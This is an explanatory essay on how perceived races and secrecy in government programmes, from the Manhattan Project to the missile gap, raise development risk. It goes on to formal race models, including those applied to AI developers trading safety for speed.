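# Races, secrecy and misjudged risk in government technology programmes

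## How could a government programme be dangerous before its technology is ever used?

In the twentieth century, several governments rushed to develop weapons of unprecedented power in large, secret programmes. The best known is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Other countries ran nuclear programmes too, and some governments have tried to turn diseases into weapons. Most debate about such weapons concerns what their owners might do with them. A narrower question is whether rivalry, secrecy and pressure from colleagues make the programmes themselves less safe, and the people inside them worse at judging the danger.

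A state programme is a development effort that a government directs, funds and controls, whoever employs the staff. The Manhattan Project was one, even though private companies ran its largest plants. The programmes most relevant to this question aim at a transformative technology, one that changes the general course of human affairs, as nuclear weapons did.

### Harm from building and harm from use

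Development risk is the risk that comes from building and testing a technology rather than from using it deliberately. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes a clear case in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb under the name Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of 5 megatons because they assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed a great deal, so the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force and irradiated a far larger area than they had planned for.

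At Hiroshima, by contrast, the bomb worked much as its designers intended, and the harm came from the decision to drop it on a city. According to Ord, about 70,000 people died at once and 140,000 within five months.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A treaty or a cautious president may prevent a weapon's use, but neither corrects a wrong calculation on the eve of a test. (A programme can also raise the risk of use indirectly, for instance when a rival copies its designs. That harm belongs with deliberate use.)

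The risk that matters most here is catastrophic risk, which is a chance of very many deaths or worse, up to human extinction. Castle Bravo was not a catastrophe on that scale. The Manhattan Project's scientists faced at least one question about harm that large, whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere alight, and they had to answer it before their first test.

### The Manhattan Project in outline

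In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that a uranium nucleus splits into two roughly equal pieces when a neutron strikes it, a process physicists named fission. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If the reaction is left unchecked, it becomes an explosion. By April 1939 a French team had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, so physicists everywhere could see that a bomb might be possible.

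Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had taken refuge in the United States, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt, and an adviser presented its contents to the president that October. Roosevelt hesitated over the money but agreed the next morning. He reasoned that the country could not risk Hitler alone possessing such bombs, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010).

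Very little happened for three years. A poorly run committee oversaw the work, and the government spent about $15 million in all. Ord dates the major commitment from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received a high priority rating. The government spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years as it had over the previous three.

Most of the money went on making the explosive material. About 60% went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, from the much more common uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so separating them required enormous plants. About 20% went to Hanford in Washington State, where reactors turned uranium-238 into plutonium, a second possible explosive, which chemists could extract more easily. Only about 4% went to the Los Alamos laboratory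 in New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs.

The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's workforce is 125,000. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, traces it to a once-secret personnel report that puts peak employment by contractors at 125,310, in June 1944. Many more people worked on the project over its lifetime because turnover was very high, averaging 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, roughly one American in 250. The project was a smaller share of the economy than this may suggest, as Ord puts the total bill at $1.83 billion, or nine days of American war spending.

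The scientists exploded the first device in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The dates in Milestone Documents' *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima* put President Harry Truman's briefing on the project's existence only twelve weeks earlier. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

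### Two kinds of race and two kinds of secrecy

A race here means a contest in which each side gains by finishing first and can go faster by spending less on safety. In a perceived race, a side believes it is in such a contest, whether or not its rival is competing. The difference matters for the atomic bomb, because the German programme was little nearer to a weapon in 1945 than at the start of the war. But a perceived race may feel exactly like a real one to the people inside a programme.

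External secrecy hides a programme's existence, methods or progress from rivals and the public. Compartmentalisation is secrecy within a programme, so each person learns only what their own task requires. The Manhattan Project used both.

*Security and the Manhattan Project*, by the National Counterintelligence Center, gives the official reasons for external secrecy. The project's leaders wanted to keep the enemy ignorant of Allied interest in atomic weapons, avoid giving Germany a reason to speed up its own work, hinder spies and saboteurs, and preserve surprise. At home, they also feared for their funding if too many American officials knew, according to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. As the project neared success, Groves counted seven members of Congress who had official knowledge of the bomb.

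This secrecy was far from complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes its figure from the number of leak investigations in the project's official history. Soviet agents also obtained detailed designs. External secrecy therefore kept information from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union, which makes it harder to argue that the military benefit outweighed the loss of outside scrutiny.

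Compartmentalisation also limited what the atomic bomb project's own employees knew. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, announced on the day of the Hiroshima bombing that no one had been given more information than their particular job absolutely required (Stimson 1945, *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*). Shapin cites Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon.

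A programme can be secret from outsiders without much compartmentalisation, which restricts what its own staff can share with each other. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let leading scientists discuss problems across specialisms, while the laboratory stayed hidden from the outside world. The two kinds of secrecy probably affect safety differently, because external secrecy excludes outsiders who might notice a mistake, while compartmentalisation can keep insiders from getting facts they need from colleagues.

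### Judging danger from the inside

Epistemic conditions are the circumstances that make a judgement more or less likely to be right, such as outside review, time and freedom to dissent. They do not determine whether it is right, so a hurried calculation that nobody checks may still be correct.

Ord applies this idea to the wartime work on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously and assigning very able people to it, but regrets that they worked in "poor epistemic conditions". Secrecy ruled out external review. The scientists also knew that the bomb would greatly benefit their country, which left them open to motivated thinking, the tendency to find an argument convincing because one wants its conclusion to be true. He adds that it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, to decide on humanity's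 behalf whether the check was thorough enough. This objection is about who had the authority to decide, so it would hold even if the calculation were flawless.

On this account, the project lacked independent review, meaning checks by competent people who do not answer to those who want the programme to proceed. Stimson did say, however, that because Congress could not keep a close check on the spending, eminent scientists and industrial leaders had examined key scientific phases from time to time. He said their task was to make sure that the project's potential justified the expense. He did not say who chose them, or whether they ever asked if the work was safe. So his statement is evidence that a secret programme can arrange expert scrutiny, but it is rather weak evidence that anyone scrutinised this programme's dangers.

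A team may also fall into groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group's desire for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives. Groupthink is narrower than motivated thinking because it requires a group that values its own unity, while even a scientist working alone can want a comfortable answer.

### Five claims, and what would count against them

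The argument that such programmes misjudge their own dangers is a chain of five claims, some better supported than others.

1. Belief in a rival creates urgency. Otto Frisch, co-author of the memorandum that set off the British bomb effort, later explained that he had carried on because some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Announcing the attack on Hiroshima, Truman (1945), in *White House Press Release on Hiroshima*, spoke of a "race of discovery against the Germans". A programme that dawdled while its leaders believed in a rival would count against the claim, as would one that kept up its pace after the belief had gone. The American record contains some of the former: Roosevelt heard the warning about Germany in 1939 and serious spending began three years later. Belief in a rival is evidently not enough by itself. It has to take hold among people who can command resources.

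2. Urgency reduces spending on safety. Spending here includes time and the attention of scarce experts; the Manhattan Project had money to spare, but it could not readily find more first-rate physicists. In December 1942 its leaders decided to build full-scale plants while, as Stimson acknowledged, numerous problems remained unsolved. He called this a calculated risk, though the stake he had in mind was mainly the investment. Groves's remark that "Speed of accomplishment was paramount" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he was explaining decisions about security, including the clearance of staff. Some facts point the other way. The planners chose large, isolated sites for Oak Ridge and Hanford partly as a precaution against hazards they could not yet specify, and engineers built a remotely operated plant to protect workers from radiation while they extracted plutonium. To support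 the claim one needs cases where haste removed a precaution that people would otherwise have taken. If hurried and unhurried programmes take much the same precautions, it is false.

3. Secrecy removes outside checks and divides safety knowledge. This joins two claims, one about each kind of secrecy, and they could come apart. A hidden programme whose independent reviewers saw everything and had the power to stop a test would be a counterexample to the part about outside checks. Records showing that warnings regularly reached the workers at risk, in spite of the compartments, would undermine the part about safety knowledge.

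4. People inside have reasons to believe the work is safe and necessary. They may be loyal to their country, afraid of the enemy, or reluctant to think that years of effort were a mistake. As it stands the claim is almost too easy to satisfy, since nearly everyone has reasons of this sort. The version worth testing is that such reasons actually shift people's judgements. Insiders who raise alarms against their own interest are evidence against it, and the Manhattan Project had some. The worry about the atmosphere came from within. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering informed terms of surrender. They were objecting to use, so the petition reveals little about how they judged development risk. It does show that dissent was possible, and Ord's account of the aftermath, in which Groves fired many of the signatories, shows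 what it could cost.

5. Errors about grave risks therefore survive. Wartime reactor research offers a rough parallel. British and German physicists both mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, and both wrote it off as a reactor material. The Americans later corrected the British. Nobody corrected the Germans, who never discovered the mistake. This is the pattern one would predict if isolation preserves errors, although this error concerned performance and not danger. There is a complication as well: Soviet physicists had published an accurate result in a leading journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it. Openness gives others a chance to correct a mistake, but they still have to take it. The claim would be in trouble if secret programmes turned out to catch their grave errors in time, or if open research let just as many through.

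The conclusion can hold even if some of the earlier claims do not. Secrecy and wishful thinking could preserve a dangerous error in a peacetime programme with no rival. It is also possible for all the earlier claims to be true and the harm to be small, if the scientists mostly get the answer right in the first place, because poor conditions for judging risk only raise the chance that an error goes unnoticed.

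### How much one case can support

Ord wrote for people trying to develop other transformative technologies, such as AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He chose the atomic bomb because the leading figures understood its importance from the start, because historians have documented it unusually well, and because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it, which allows some comparison. His report is a synthesis that relies heavily on two histories by Richard Rhodes. It mostly stops in 1945, and it has much more material to draw on for the one wartime programme that succeeded than for those that failed.

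He warns readers not to "over fit to this one case" and suggests studying others, including the space race, wartime radar and the sequencing of the human genome. He notes that technological development involves a good deal of chance and might have gone differently even in the same circumstances. Writing in 2022, he also expected the next case to differ from the bomb because the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not themselves weapons, and companies might do more of the work than governments.

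Those comparisons are sensible for learning how urgent technical projects succeed, but less useful for learning how a programme judges a grave danger it creates, because none of those projects posed a comparable threat to outsiders during development. Later nuclear tests and work on biological weapons are closer comparisons, since a mistake in the laboratory or on the test site could kill people who had never heard of the programme.

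## Were the rivals really racing?

States hurry development when they believe a rival is close. The risks of hurrying may be justified if that belief is usually right, but if it is often wrong, states take those risks for nothing and may bring a dangerous technology into the world sooner than anyone else would have.

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield argues that the United States twice mistakenly believed it was in a race. In the 1940s its scientists thought they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s its defence analysts thought the Soviet Union was about to overtake it in long-range missiles. Belfield holds that both rivals had decided against an all-out effort, so the main effect was that the United States sped up a dangerous development on its own. The records mostly support him, though both rivals were doing more than this summary suggests.

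### The German bomb

Allied scientists had good grounds for worry in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel prizewinner, was working for the Nazi government. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939 and set up a secret project in the war office straight afterwards. According to HistoryNet, the Allies knew the Germans had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. Later in the war, Allied raids damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor, and the Germans quickly repaired it. This was evidence that Germany could pursue a bomb and was interested in reactors, but much weaker evidence that it was building the factories a bomb would need.

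Germany decided against a full industrial effort in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was short of raw materials and labour, which it needed for other weapons. And Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, German research continued, but nobody organised it into anything like the Manhattan Project. The American crash programme, under General Groves, began about three months after Germany's decision.

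Before that, the two countries were more evenly matched than the word "illusion" implies. Ord judges that Germany had made a moderate political commitment by 1939, while the American programme was still under its ineffective committee. German scientists worked out in July 1940 that a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb, only two months after the Americans did. But they seem never to have considered using fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb would fizzle, and until February 1945 they tried to build reactors with the uranium arranged inefficiently in layers. Nobody in Washington could have counted on such serious mistakes in 1941.

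The Allies did surprisingly little to find out how far the German bomb project had progressed. Ord finds this puzzling, given how much they feared a German bomb and how hard they worked to sabotage the Norwegian plant. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence describes a belief that the German project was significantly ahead, which lasted until American intelligence learned otherwise in 1944. Spying on a secret laboratory in wartime Germany would have been difficult, and a report that there was no bomb project might have looked like deception. Even so, the Allies hardly tried to check their belief, though they were spending vast sums because of it.

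Groves eventually ordered an intelligence operation called the Alsos Mission. Its teams followed the advancing armies through Europe, and the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) credits them with capturing most of the leading German atomic scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of research documents. The mission made its decisive find at Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. The German scientists there would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found their papers. He later wrote, in a passage reproduced in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, that the papers proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors.

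By then the United States had probably spent most of the money, because about half of the project's cost fell in 1944. The work did not slow down, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned on learning that there was no German bomb to deter. Fear of Germany helps to explain why the project began and grew, but it cannot explain the pace of the last eight months.

### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have so many more ICBMs that it could destroy American bombers on their airfields and escape retaliation.

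In November 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives these figures in a history reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume on the episode. Kaplan found no solid evidence for the estimate of 500. The agencies had earlier predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because they thought the Soviet Union would need that many to attack its American targets. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force analysts in effect applied the same number to missiles.

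The agencies revised their forecasts repeatedly over the next four years. The table gives numbers of Soviet ICBM launchers from Bird and Bird and from two declassified State Department estimates, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961: main estimate | Launchers in 1961: Air Force | Launchers in mid-1963: main estimate | Launchers in mid-1963: Air Force |
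|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 (CIA view; no agreed figure) | between about 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual, from later analysis | 4 | | 91 | |

In February 1960, then, the agencies overestimated the force only sixteen months ahead by a factor of 35 to 50.

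Some of the people involved could see that the estimates of Soviet missile strength looked wrong. An expert panel that advised the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but when it met in August it learned of only 15. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, reckoned that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had found signs of construction on that scale. In August 1960 the agencies acknowledged that they could not identify a single operational launch site away from the test range. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that the failure to find any sites was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

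It was hard to prove that missiles were absent from a country the size of the Soviet Union. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of it when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, ending the flights. That August, a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights. By September 1961, analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had ruled out many suspected sites and found three missile complexes still under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also told his handlers that spring that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented.

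Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, spent these years at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation sponsored by the Air Force. His memoir, which Belfield quotes at length, is good evidence that belief in a rival creates urgency. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, and he and another young analyst declined RAND's generous pension because they did not expect to live to collect it.

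Ellsberg is less reliable on the numbers. He recalled an estimate of exactly four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones, which Belfield dates to June 1961. But that month the intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 50 to 100, and the figure of four comes from later reconstruction. On the September estimate, the American lead was between less than two to one and four to one. There was still no missile gap, but officials had less reason for confidence than Ellsberg's ten to one suggests.

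Ellsberg thought the small size of the Soviet force all but disproved the belief that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest. If they had wanted to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, he argued, the years from 1959 to 1962 were their only chance, and they did not take it. The intelligence analysts explained the small force differently. They inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome for large-scale use, and to press on with a smaller successor. Work on bases for the new missile began in late 1959. So the Soviet Union was building an ICBM force, but more slowly than the Americans feared, possibly because of engineering problems rather than peaceful intentions.

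The missile gap did not start the American programme either. The United States attempted its first ICBM test in June 1957, more than two months before the Soviet success. After Sputnik it began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and it deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959. It was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. Belfield suggests that the false alarm brought ICBMs forward by around five years, but this is conjecture, and five years seems high for a programme already testing missiles. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but that the surge in Soviet tests and space launches caused it. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Sputnik would surely have alarmed Americans whatever the estimates were.

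The build-up continued after the picture was corrected. Bird and Bird credit the September 1961 estimate with allowing a more rational approach to weapons buying in 1962 and 1963, but Belfield observes that the United States did not slow down on ICBMs, just as the Manhattan Project had not slowed down after Strasbourg. Belief in a rival is evidently much more effective at starting a sprint than the loss of that belief is at stopping one.

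### Why estimates tend to run high

The earlier "bomber gap" had followed much the same course. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American observers counted 28 of a new Soviet bomber, and the Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed. The CIA's economists later studied the tail numbers on photographed aircraft. They found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34 but none in between, and concluded that the factory was producing batches of five, not the ten that the Air Force had assumed. Some analysts eventually suspected that the same planes had flown past twice. Belfield says the Soviet Union built only 93 of the bombers. He suspects that the Soviets made a similar error about American biological weapons.

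One cause of such errors is the rival's own secrecy. When a country hides everything, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has no missiles or has hidden them well. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, claimed that the Soviets were concealing ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Secrecy also makes bluffs harder to detect, and a weaker power often has reason to bluff. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

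Worst-case planning has the same effect. It can be sensible to prepare for more missiles than one expects, because overestimating an enemy wastes money but underestimating it might lose the country. Others may then mistake the cautious number for a forecast. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors, so RAND's analysts relied on the Air Force's figures. When they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 ICBMs, they thought they were being more than reasonable, not knowing that some agencies expected just 50. "My clearances had been my undoing," Ellsberg wrote, because access to secret estimates had kept him absorbed in the wrong problem.

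Self-interest was another factor. A large Soviet missile force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate, and the Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas ICBM, told the CIA's director that his staff must be undercounting Soviet tests. They had counted six, and Lanphier's company reckoned that a missile needed at least twenty before it was ready for service. The count was correct, and by the company's standard, so few tests should have cast doubt on the forecast.

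American experts sometimes underestimated the Soviet Union too. The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, came almost four years earlier than they had expected, according to Houghton. Kaplan's account of Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, suggests one likely reason. Brewer had worked at Oak Ridge during the war and could not believe that another country could repeat what he and his colleagues had done. Because he had been wrong about the bomb, other agencies distrusted the Navy's low missile figures, which were the closest to the truth.

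Belfield meant his examples as a cautionary tale, and they cannot show how common false races are. When a reader objected that he had focused on cases that suited his argument, he agreed that they would be inadequate evidence of a general pattern.

### Acting on a belief that may be wrong

A mistaken belief can still be reasonable. When Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, Germany had not yet decided against a bomb, and the British had concluded that one was feasible. Belfield himself accepts that the scientists were arguably right to take part, given what they knew. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* similarly defends the missile estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous". This defence is less convincing for 1960, when the Army had already pointed out the flaw. In the German case, too, the stronger criticism is of the failure to check the belief between 1942 and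 1944.

Acting on a small probability can make sense. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a rival is building a new weapon, that it will certainly succeed if nobody competes with it, and that its sole possession of the weapon would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm of doing nothing is then 20% of 100, or 20 units.

Suppose that starting a programme costs 8 units whatever the rival does. This covers the money, the accidents and the harm from having the weapon in the world. In return, it cuts an active rival's chance of sole possession from 100% to 25%. The expected harm becomes

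8 + (20% × 25% × 100) = 13.

Starting is the better choice even though there is probably no rival. On these assumptions, it remains better as long as the chance of a rival is above about 11%.

The answer changes if starting provokes the rival. Suppose a country that would otherwise have stayed out has a 50% chance of hearing about the programme and joining in. The chance of facing a competitor rises from 20% to 60%, since half of the remaining 80% now compete, and the expected harm becomes

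8 + (60% × 25% × 100) = 23.

This is worse than doing nothing. The balance tips once the chance of provoking the rival exceeds 35%.

Checking first can also greatly reduce expected harm. A country that could learn immediately and with certainty whether it had a rival would start only if it had one. Again leaving provocation aside, its expected harm would fall from 13 to 6.6, although better information might also change how hard each side raced. The same calculation applies to the decision to continue. If the finds at Strasbourg cut the chance of a German bomb to 2%, the expected harm would be 2 from stopping and 8.5 from continuing, provided the programme's own 8 units of harm still lay ahead. Much of that harm was still to come, because most of the money had been spent but nobody had yet tested or used a bomb.

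In the 1940s, one country's atomic programme could provoke a rival to pursue its own. The Soviet Union expanded its atomic work in 1942, after its spies reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima proved that one was possible. It tested its own bomb in 1949. In 1953, a year after the Americans, it tested a weapon that drew some of its power from fusion. The United States had entered a race against Germany, which dropped out, and helped to bring in a much more capable rival.

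It is uncertain how far the Americans were responsible for this. The Soviet Union had run an official nuclear programme since 1939. Boaz Barak (2023), in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time.

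## When does competition make developers take more risk?

The harm a programme does depends on how carefully people work, although the earlier calculation of whether to start one treated that harm as fixed at 8 units. People who fear losing a race may work less carefully. History is poor evidence of this, because nobody can observe how the same scientists would have behaved without a rival. Researchers can instead build a formal model, in which they specify what each developer wants and calculate how much risk it would accept. Such a model can show when cutting corners would be worthwhile for a developer, but not that any real programme did so.

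### A race between two teams

Much of this work starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman designed it for races to build artificial intelligence, but they note that it also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

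A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is its chance of succeeding. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The laggard prefers to overtake if

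s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply, s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If the leading team is ahead by 0.3 and enmity (e) is 1, the winner's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Reducing e to 0.5 raises the winner's safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. If the teams are level and there is any enmity, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Both teams then get nothing, although each would have had an even chance of winning if both had chosen complete safety.

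To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, evenly between 0 and μ. Complete safety always costs one unit of score, so when μ is high, skill counts for more than corner-cutting. With two teams, a lead of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², because small leads are more common than large ones. Multiplying this by the chance of disaster, 1 − Δ/e, and integrating from 0 to e gives an average risk of

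e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

as long as μ is at least e. The general formula in the paper reduces to the same expression for two teams. Only the ratio of e to μ matters, so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling μ.

| Enmity (e) and range of capability (μ) | Average risk, two teams | Average risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| e = 1, μ = 2, or e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 42% | 67% |
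| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk once μ is high enough. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a large field is less likely to have a weak winner. But the exception matters little in practice. When e is 0.5, five teams are safer than two under their formulas only if μ is above about 3.8, and the risk is then only about 5% with either number of teams.

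In this model, a team without a rival would take every precaution because it would gain nothing by hurrying. Each team also knows exactly how likely it is to cause a disaster, so the model leaves out the possibility that a programme is dangerous because its own scientists have misjudged the risk.

It does show why a perceived race can be as dangerous as a real one. The leader responds to the lead it thinks it has. If e is 1, a team that knows it is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% chance of disaster. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it accepts a 90% chance, and nearly all of the extra risk brings no benefit.

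### Sharing the prize

The model has one winner, and how the loser fares depends entirely on e. The atomic race differed somewhat, since finishing first gave the United States only a four-year monopoly. But developers act on what they expect, and Roosevelt's fear that only Hitler would have the bomb corresponds to an e close to 1. Assuming a single winner can therefore describe developers' decisions well even if the race turns out differently.

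If developers could share the prize, they would have less reason to hurry. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to the model, under which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losers value those donations more than they value profits in a rival's hands, so the pledge lowers the effective enmity. Suppose that e is 1, that the firms pledge half the prize, and that they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity is then

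(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625.

With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 52%. Bova and colleagues also found that firms often gain by joining, and gain most when the competition is most dangerous.

Governments would find this harder to copy, because Bova and colleagues assume a prize that can be divided, which is reasonable for profits but much less so for a military advantage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies an arrangement better suited to states, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

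### Safety that costs speed

All these models rely on a trade-off between safety and speed. For advanced AI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this an "alignment tax": testing whether a system behaves as people intend takes time that a developer could have spent making progress.

The trade-off does not hold for every precaution. Operating the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant remotely protected the schedule as well as the workers, since a serious accident there would have delayed the bomb. A developer in a hurry has good reason to prevent accidents that would stop its own work, but much less reason to guard against a rare catastrophe, because those precautions take time and almost never make a visible difference. So the assumption of a trade-off seems to fit catastrophic risk better than ordinary industrial safety.

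Even where the trade-off holds, better safety techniques may reduce risk by less than hoped, because developers can use part of the improvement to go faster. In the two-team race, for example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's level of precautions is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If a new technique halved the chance of disaster at every level of precaution and nobody changed their behaviour, the risk would fall to 20%.

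But the technique also makes it less dangerous for the laggard to overtake by dropping precautions, so the leader has to drop some of its own to stay in front. The leader can keep its precautions no higher than 0.3, because above that level the laggard could catch up by abandoning all of its own. The chance of disaster is then 35% (half of 70%), and three quarters of the possible benefit is lost.

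A smaller improvement can even increase the risk. Suppose the technique removes only a tenth of the risk. By overtaking, the laggard now gives up 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of its chance of success, instead of 0.3. The same reasoning as before limits the leader's chance of success to 0.27/0.5 = 54%, so the risk rises from 40% to 46%. This increase occurs in moderate rivalries but not when e is 1, because then the laggard was already prepared to abandon every precaution and the leader has nothing further to fear.

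States may also have to decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models that decision. In the model, a state that is behind uses the risky technology before catching up with the leader only if it is a capable competitor and the rivals are more than moderately hostile to each other.

### Who suffers from a disaster

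Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. This fits the risk of igniting the atmosphere fairly well, since that would have killed the bomb's designers along with everyone else, but it fits Castle Bravo poorly, because the fallout landed around the test site and not on the rival. When the victims are outsiders, developers have less reason to be careful than the model implies.

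The harm can also fall mainly on the careless developer. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many steps in which unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers in the model tend to copy whatever has worked well for others, rather than acting with perfect rationality.

Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, and the final prize is much larger than the rewards along the way. If everyone is unsafe, everyone's gains arrive 1.5 times as quickly but survive only if there is no setback. Developers are therefore better off if all of them are safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize whenever it competes with a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%.

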